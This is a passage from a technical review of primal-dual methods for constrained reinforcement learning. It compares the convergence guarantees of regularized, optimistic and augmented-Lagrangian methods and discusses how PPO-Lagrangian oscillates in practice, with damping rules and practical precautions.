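Both the ties and the cycles in the running example arise because the Lagrangian is linear in p. Regularization adds curvature. The usual choice is to add τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The maximizer is then unique:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(1 − λ)/τ)).

The multiplier λ now determines the policy, but small errors in λ can change the policy a lot. At τ = 0.01, lowering λ from 1 to 0.99 moves p from 0.50 to 0.73. To get p within 0.01 of its target, λ has to be correct to within about 0.0004. For a general problem with m constraints, Lu and colleagues bound the effect of an error in the multiplier by a factor of order m/(τ(1 − γ)³). With one constraint, γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.01, that factor is 10⁸, although this is a worst case.

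Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) damp the cycle by regularizing both the policy and the multiplier in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*. Their method, RPG-PD, adds the entropy term and a second term, τλ²/2, which pulls the multiplier towards zero. In the running example, small loops become spirals that shrink like e^(−τt).

This has two drawbacks. First, the spiral ends at a slightly wrong point, where the constraint value falls short of the threshold by τλ. At τ = 0.01, the final policy has V_g = 0.49 instead of 0.50. Second, discrete steps widen the loop, and the damping outweighs this only if the step size is below about 8τ. At τ = 0.01, a step size of 0.1 is too large. High accuracy therefore requires a small τ, which means short steps and weak damping. Ding and colleagues set τ of order ε² and the step size η of order ε⁴. The error shrinks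 by a factor of about 1 − ητ per step, so the method needs about 1/ε⁶ steps, up to logarithmic factors. They also show that a slightly stricter threshold eliminates the final policy's constraint violation if ε is small enough.

Their analysis covers a single constraint and keeps every action probability above a small minimum. For fixed-length tasks, the 2024 paper by Müller and colleagues removes this minimum and allows several constraints, but its method needs about 1/ε¹⁰ steps.

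### Letting the policy keep up with the price

In October 2026 Lu and colleagues obtained better rates by starting from dual descent. With entropy in the objective, each multiplier has a single best policy, so the dual function is smooth and gradient descent can find its minimum. For each multiplier, an inner loop of about log(1/ε) natural gradient steps nearly solves the Lagrangian problem. With a small quadratic term in λ added, the method takes about 1/ε² policy steps in total, up to logarithmic factors.

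The inner loop can be cut to a single policy step if the multiplier moves slowly enough. The best policy then changes little between multiplier updates, so one step from the current policy is enough to stay close to it. This requires multiplier steps of order ε⁴ and leads to about 1/ε⁵ iterations. If the run begins by accurately solving the Lagrangian problem for the initial multiplier, the policy starts close to its target, where natural gradient steps converge much faster. Larger multiplier steps, of order ε^2.5, are then safe, and about 1/ε^3.5 iterations suffice. Taking two policy steps per multiplier step reduces this to 1/ε^2.75.

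When this loop ends, Lu and colleagues fix the multiplier at its final value, restart from the initial policy, and return the policy they reach after about log(1/ε) more policy steps, rather than the loop's last policy. They can recover a policy from the multiplier because the entropy term leaves only one optimal policy for each multiplier, whereas the plain Lagrangian can have several.

A quadratic penalty on the constraint violation also breaks these ties. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, add such a penalty with weight β. In the running example, the maximizer becomes p = 0.5 + (1 − λ)/β, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. At β = 1, an error of 0.01 in λ moves p by only 0.01, compared with 0.23 under the entropy term at τ = 0.01. More generally, every maximizer at the best multiplier is an optimal constrained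 policy, because the penalty lowers the objective for any policy that ties under the plain Lagrangian but violates the constraint. However, the penalized problem is no longer an ordinary MDP, because its reward depends on the current policy's constraint value. The method must solve one such problem in every round, for a total of about 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations.

### Optimistic gradients

Optimistic steps also stop the cycle, by correcting for the delay without changing the Lagrangian. They replace the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, a forecast of the next gradient if the latest change continues. If both players in the running example take optimistic steps of size 0.1, a small loop shrinks by about 15% per round instead of widening by 17%.

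Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) brought this idea to constrained reinforcement learning in *ReLOAD*. They prove that for some convex-concave objectives, no pairing of one optimistic player with one ordinary player converges. Making only the multiplier optimistic can therefore fail, although it would let any standard algorithm train the policy. In the running example, with simultaneous updates and only the multiplier optimistic, a small loop keeps almost exactly the same size. If the multiplier instead updates after the policy and uses the new policy, the loop again shrinks by about 15% per round, so their result doesn't rule out every scheme with one optimistic player.

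Moskovitz and colleagues prove convergence for a version that updates occupancy measures directly. Each update optimizes over all valid occupancy measures, which is impractical in large problems. They report good experimental results for the version that updates a policy, but acknowledge that it lacks a theory.

Ding and colleagues proved that OPG-PD, a different optimistic method that does update the policy, converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error bound shrinks by a constant factor per step. The proof requires that all optimal policies have the same state-visit frequencies and that the agent can start in any state. The factor by which the bound shrinks can be extremely close to 1, because the shrinkage per step is proportional to the cube of the smallest starting probability, which is 10⁻⁹ for a start spread evenly over 1,000 states. The shrinkage also depends on a constant that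 varies with the problem in an unspecified way. In their small experiment, OPG-PD hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward of the methods that met the constraint. NPG-PD ended on a policy that violated it.

### Comparing the guarantees

The table counts policy gradient steps with exact values, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Learning from samples costs more.

| Method | Steps for error ε | To halve the error | Conditions |
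|---|---|---|---|
| RPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times the steps | one constraint; floor on action probabilities |
| OPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | log(1/ε) | a fixed number more | unique optimal state visitation; start covers all states |
| Regularized primal-dual, Müller and colleagues | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times | tasks of fixed length |
| Augmented Lagrangian, Lu and colleagues | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | inner loop; start covers all states |
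| Entropy-regularized dual descent, Lu and colleagues | 1/ε² | 4 times | inner loop |
| One policy step per multiplier step, Lu and colleagues | 1/ε^3.5 | 11 times | accurate solution of the first priced problem |

All of these methods also assume that a Slater policy exists. In their October 2026 comparison, Lu and colleagues list RPG-PD among the methods that need an initial state distribution that covers all states, but Ding and colleagues say it doesn't need one, and their theorem assumes only the Slater condition.

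With an inner loop, a method can guarantee a single policy at the 1/ε² rate, which is the same as the rate for the average of NPG-PD. Without the loop, 1/ε^3.5 is the best rate that Lu and colleagues list for a primal-dual method that does not require the starting distribution to cover all states.

The table covers policies with a separate entry for every state and action. For restricted policy classes, Lu and colleagues credit Mondal and Aggarwal's 2026 paper with a rate of 1/ε⁴ for one constraint. That result requires every direction in parameter space to change the policy by some minimum amount, which is not true of log-linear policies, whose scores are linear functions of given features. Lu and colleagues extend their own 1/ε^3.5 rate to log-linear policies if the features can represent the action values with an error of order ε⁴ (order 0.0001 for a target of ε = 0.1). Neither result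 covers general neural networks.

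## What the theory implies for PPO-Lagrangian

PPO-Lagrangian is the standard deep-learning version of the primal-dual method. It adds a Lagrange multiplier to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in small steps. Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei introduced this combination in 2019 with Safety Gym, OpenAI's set of simulated robot tasks with safety costs. None of the convergence theorems above covers PPO-Lagrangian, but they help explain when it works and how it fails.

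### The algorithm

PPO-Lagrangian works with a cost limit, and each round of training has four steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for a batch of episodes, and the algorithm averages their total cost.
2. The multiplier moves in proportion to the excess: λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − limit)).
3. Two neural networks, called critics, estimate future reward and future cost. The algorithm uses them to compute advantages A_r and A_c for the sampled actions and combines these into A = A_r − λA_c. Many implementations also divide by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier does not inflate the policy step.
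4. The policy network takes several gradient steps to increase the batch average of min(wA, clip(w, 1 − κ, 1 + κ)A), where w = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s).

The clip limits how far one batch can push the policy. If an action has a positive advantage, the objective stops rising once the action's probability has grown by a factor of 1 + κ, and the sample then stops affecting the gradient. The clip does not pull the policy and the multiplier towards their optimal values, so it limits the speed of a cycle but does not damp it.

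### Which premises fail

The convergence proof for NPG-PD relies on its exact reweighting rule, which PPO's update does not follow. PPO uses estimated advantages for sampled actions only, and it clips the objective to discourage large changes in their probabilities. Because all states share the network's parameters, the update also changes the policy in states outside the batch. The telescoping sum used to prove the 1/√T rate therefore does not apply to PPO-Lagrangian.

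The policy and multiplier updates may use different Lagrangians. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks at three difficulty levels, uses a typical set-up. The limit applies to the undiscounted cost of an episode of up to 2,000 steps, but the critics discount with γ = 0.99. The multiplier update therefore counts every cost in full, while the policy update gives less than 1% of full weight to a cost that arrives 500 steps after an action.

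The measured cost is also noisy. If episode costs have a standard deviation of 20, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of about 3.7, which is large relative to a limit of 25.

The theorem for NPG-PD specifies the multiplier's step size and an upper limit on the multiplier based on the Slater margin. Engineers usually set the step size by hand and often leave out the limit. In the running example, the ratio between the multiplier's step size and the policy's determines how far the policy swings. With equal step sizes, p swings between about 0.10 and 0.90. From the same start, making the multiplier's step size ten times larger narrows the swing to between 0.35 and 0.65, but measurement noise then moves the multiplier ten times as much. When the multiplier's step size is one-tenth of the policy's, p goes above 0.9999 and below 0.0001.

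Finally, engineers normally deploy one late checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy network, and average convergence does not cover a single policy.

### What a restricted policy class costs

The zero-gap theorem allows every possible policy, whereas a network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues measure the restriction by a number ε. For any policy, the class must contain an imitation whose action probabilities differ from the original's by at most ε in every state, adding up the absolute differences over actions. Their Theorem 2 states that the smallest value of the dual function for the restricted class falls short of the unrestricted optimum by at most

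B(1 + λ_ε)ε/(1 − γ),

where B bounds the reward and constraint signals and λ_ε is the best multiplier for a slightly stricter threshold. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) repeats the bound with the same power of 1 − γ.

That power is wrong. Small errors in the action probabilities accumulate along a path, so the occupancy measures can differ by up to ε/(1 − γ). Turning occupancy into value multiplies this by another 1/(1 − γ), which the proof by Paternain and colleagues omits. The bound should be

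B(1 + λ_ε)ε/(1 − γ)²,

and the stricter threshold that defines λ_ε must be higher than the original by Bε/(1 − γ)².

A small example confirms the error. An agent earns 1 per step until it takes the action "leave", after which it earns nothing. The constraint is so loose that its optimal multiplier is zero. Every policy in the class must choose "leave" with probability at least ε/2. At γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the best unrestricted policy earns 100, and the best policy in the class earns about 95.3. The loss of about 4.7 exceeds the printed bound of 0.1 but is within the corrected bound of 10.

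A policy class can have a dual value close to the optimum and still have a large duality gap. In the running example, the deterministic policies have exactly the optimal dual value but a gap of 0.5. If the class can imitate every policy, the corrected bound also applies to the gap, because the class can imitate the best policy for the stricter threshold and the imitation still meets the original one. If no policy meets the stricter threshold, λ_ε is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

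Paternain and colleagues made the policy class coarser in a gridworld with two bridges by merging states, which forces the agent to act the same way in all the merged states. The duality gap grew as the class became coarser, and with very coarse classes the agent could not learn a successful policy.

They also acknowledge that common networks are not universal in the required sense, because they output only the mean of an action distribution and sometimes its variance. Suppose a good policy steers left or right around an obstacle with equal probability. A single narrow bell curve can match only one of the two peaks, so ε is about 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Such networks may still perform well, because ε measures the worst case over all policies and a task may need only policies that the network can represent.

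### Switching off the randomness

After training, engineers often stop sampling actions and instead use the most likely action or the mean of the action distribution. This can violate a constraint that the policy met by mixing actions. In the running example, a policy that chooses "fast" with probability 0.51 has a constraint value of 0.49, just below the threshold of 0.5. Its deterministic version always chooses "fast", so its constraint value is 0.

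With continuous actions, switching off the policy's randomness can raise or lower the cost. Suppose a robot incurs a cost whenever it exceeds a speed limit, and its random actions spread its speed around a mean just above the limit. It breaks the limit about half the time when it samples its actions, but all the time when it uses the mean. If the mean is just below the limit, using it removes the cost.

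Many tasks have good deterministic policies. With continuous actions, driving at a moderate speed may replace a mixture of fast and slow. An agent can also alternate between actions over time. Moskovitz and colleagues tested a problem with two states in which the agent may take the rewarded action at most half the time. At γ = 0.99, a deterministic policy that alternates between the states takes that action for a discounted share of 0.4975 or 0.5025, depending on where it starts, so it either meets the limit or slightly exceeds it. But PPO-Lagrangian trains a stochastic policy, and its update does not ensure that the deterministic version of that policy is safe.

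The remedy is to measure cost with the same action rule that the deployed agent will use. Published results may not do this. An appendix to *CRAX*, for example, describes the reported costs as sums from training episodes, in which the policy samples its actions.

### Swings that averages hide

Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker to move forward while keeping its height below a limit. The learning curves looked smooth when averaged over several random seeds (independent training runs), but within a single run the agent swung between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground. It often finished training at one of these extremes. If eight runs cycle out of step, their average swings only about a third as much as each run does.

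These agents used algorithms other than PPO. The experiment also does not show how common oscillation is, because the researchers chose tasks and limits that made standard methods oscillate. They found that an existing benchmark used limits extreme enough to avoid oscillation. At an extreme limit, either the reward or the constraint dominates, so the agent has little to balance.

Ding and colleagues saw the same oscillation in their small random constrained MDP, using exact tables instead of neural networks. It occurred in NPG-PD and in three methods that use an inner loop to solve the Lagrangian problem for a fixed multiplier. Those three methods made 53 multiplier updates, with 20 policy steps per update. The oscillation therefore doesn't require neural networks or sampling noise, though they may make it worse.

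PPO-Lagrangian also oscillates. Tomilin and colleagues trained it on a four-legged robot with a speed limit, using two separate implementations and simulators. In both, the cost oscillated around the limit of 25, even when averaged over ten runs.

### Damping the multiplier

The multiplier adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. It therefore stays high after the cost has returned to the limit. In 2020 Adam Stooke, Joshua Achiam and Pieter Abbeel proposed a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule for the multiplier. With e for the measured cost minus the limit, the rule is

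λ = max(0, K_p e + K_i × (sum of past e) + K_d × (latest change in e)).

The proportional term raises the multiplier during a violation and removes the increase as soon as the violation ends. In the running example, it turns the closed loops into spirals. With K_p = K_i = 1, K_d = 0 and very small steps, a small loop shrinks by about 80% per round. Unlike regularization, the rule leaves the resting point at the optimum, because e is zero there.

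The quadratic penalty of an augmented Lagrangian has the same effect when the policy takes gradient steps. The gradient weights cost by max(0, λ + βe), which adds proportional control with K_p = β to the usual integral term. Lu and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over, because PPO does not solve the penalized problem in every round.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which estimates unknown influences on a system and compensates for them. Their rule also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and falls smoothly to the limit. It is equivalent to a PID rule applied to the gap between cost and target, plus a correction for the target's curvature. In the best cases, they report reductions of 74% in the rate of violations,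 89% in their size and 67% in average cost. The moving target allows violations early in training by design.

The evidence on PID control is mixed. In *CRAX*, at the lowest difficulty level, it produced less violation during training than plain PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either method violated the limit. Ding and colleagues found that, in a small MDP, it barely oscillated but was "highly sub-optimal". They gave all methods the same step size, 0.1, so the result may reflect poorly chosen gains (the K coefficients). A steady policy that is optimal for its current multiplier and exactly meets the limit would be an optimal constrained policy, so a suboptimal plateau suggests that the run had not converged. Moskovitz and colleagues also found that PID control scored below their optimistic method on all the tasks they had selected for oscillation.

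### When the plain version is enough

The strongest evidence for plain PPO-Lagrangian comes from *CRAX*. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and called it safe on a task if its final cost was below 25. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in 23 of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty, more than any other method, and its cost in the remaining one was 25.3. The PID version was safe in 19 and exceeded the limit by at most 1.5 in the other five, so the difference between the two methods is smaller than the counts suggest.

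The costs are averages over seeds, so they do not show that 23 of 24 individual runs were safe. Unconstrained PPO also met the limit in three of the 24 settings, so the constraint was not needed there.

PPO-Lagrangian's weakness in this benchmark was low reward. At the middle level of Point Goal, in which a small robot drives to targets among hazards, it earned a reward of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3. P3O, which penalizes violations directly, earned 64.1 at a cost of 23.4. If the multiplier is positive and the cost is far below the limit, the multiplier should keep falling until the cost rises to the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's low cost therefore suggests slow or failed learning rather than a multiplier at its correct value.

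The PPO settings can matter more than the constraint handling. On Point Push, where the robot pushes a block, reducing the clipping parameter κ from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, while its cost stayed near 25.

Tomilin and colleagues also varied the multiplier's learning rate on three tasks at the lowest difficulty level. Each entry gives reward and then cost, averaged over three seeds:

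| Multiplier learning rate | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34.5 / 24.5 | 32.1 / 25.2 | 56.8 / 24.0 |
| 10 | 34.4 / 24.9 | 39.4 / 25.1 | 50.7 / 22.3 |
| 30 | 34.1 / 25.0 | 23.7 / 24.9 | 40.6 / 28.3 |

Final cost hardly changed on the first two tasks, but on Reacher Reach, where a robot arm must avoid hazards, the final cost with the fastest multiplier exceeded the limit by 13%. Three seeds are too few to rank the rewards. The test also did not include rates below 3, where the running example predicts wider swings. Averages of final costs cannot show swings within a run.

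For a simulated task where an average cost near the limit is good enough, these results favour trying the plain algorithm first and tuning PPO before changing the multiplier rule. A single deployed robot needs more checks.

### Practical precautions

An engineer should plot each run's cost and multiplier separately, because averaging over seeds can hide a cycle. Sampling noise can look like oscillation, but in a real cycle the multiplier peaks after the cost does, as the cost falls back through the limit.

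If a run cycles, an earlier checkpoint may be better than the last one. In the running example, the policy passes through the optimum twice per loop. In larger problems, a policy that meets the limit may still earn little reward, so the engineer has to measure both the reward and the constrained quantity.

The engineer should measure the cost on fresh episodes, because the checkpoint with the lowest recorded cost may have had a lucky batch. With a standard deviation of 20 per episode, 128 episodes give a standard error of about 1.8. To be 95% confident that the true cost is below 25, the engineer should accept only a measured cost below about 22. An engineer who compares many checkpoints this way should test the chosen one again on new episodes.

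Training against a stricter limit leaves room for such errors. Ding and colleagues raised the threshold by 0.1 in their small MDP, and the final policies of their regularized and optimistic methods then met the original constraint with some slack. A stricter limit also lowers the reward. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian, tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 increased it. The best reward is a concave function of the threshold, which predicts this pattern.

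A much stricter limit can keep a whole episode safe with high probability. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* shows that if the expected number of unsafe steps per episode is at most δ, the whole episode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. A limit of 0.05 expected unsafe steps per episode therefore ensures at least a 95% chance of a safe episode, regardless of its length. However, a policy that meets this limit may not exist, or may earn almost no reward.

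Damping the multiplier requires choosing gains. In the *CRAX* tests on Reacher Reach, raising K_p from 1 to 30 lowered the PID version's cost from 25.4 to 23.2 but halved its reward, from 81.2 to 40.5, again with only three seeds.

Capping the multiplier keeps it from growing so large during a long violation that the agent stays overcautious long afterwards. As in NPG-PD, setting the cap requires an estimate of the Slater margin. If the cap is below the optimal multiplier, the violation becomes permanent. In the running example, with a cap of 0.9, "fast" always has the higher penalized reward, so the policy eventually chooses it every time.
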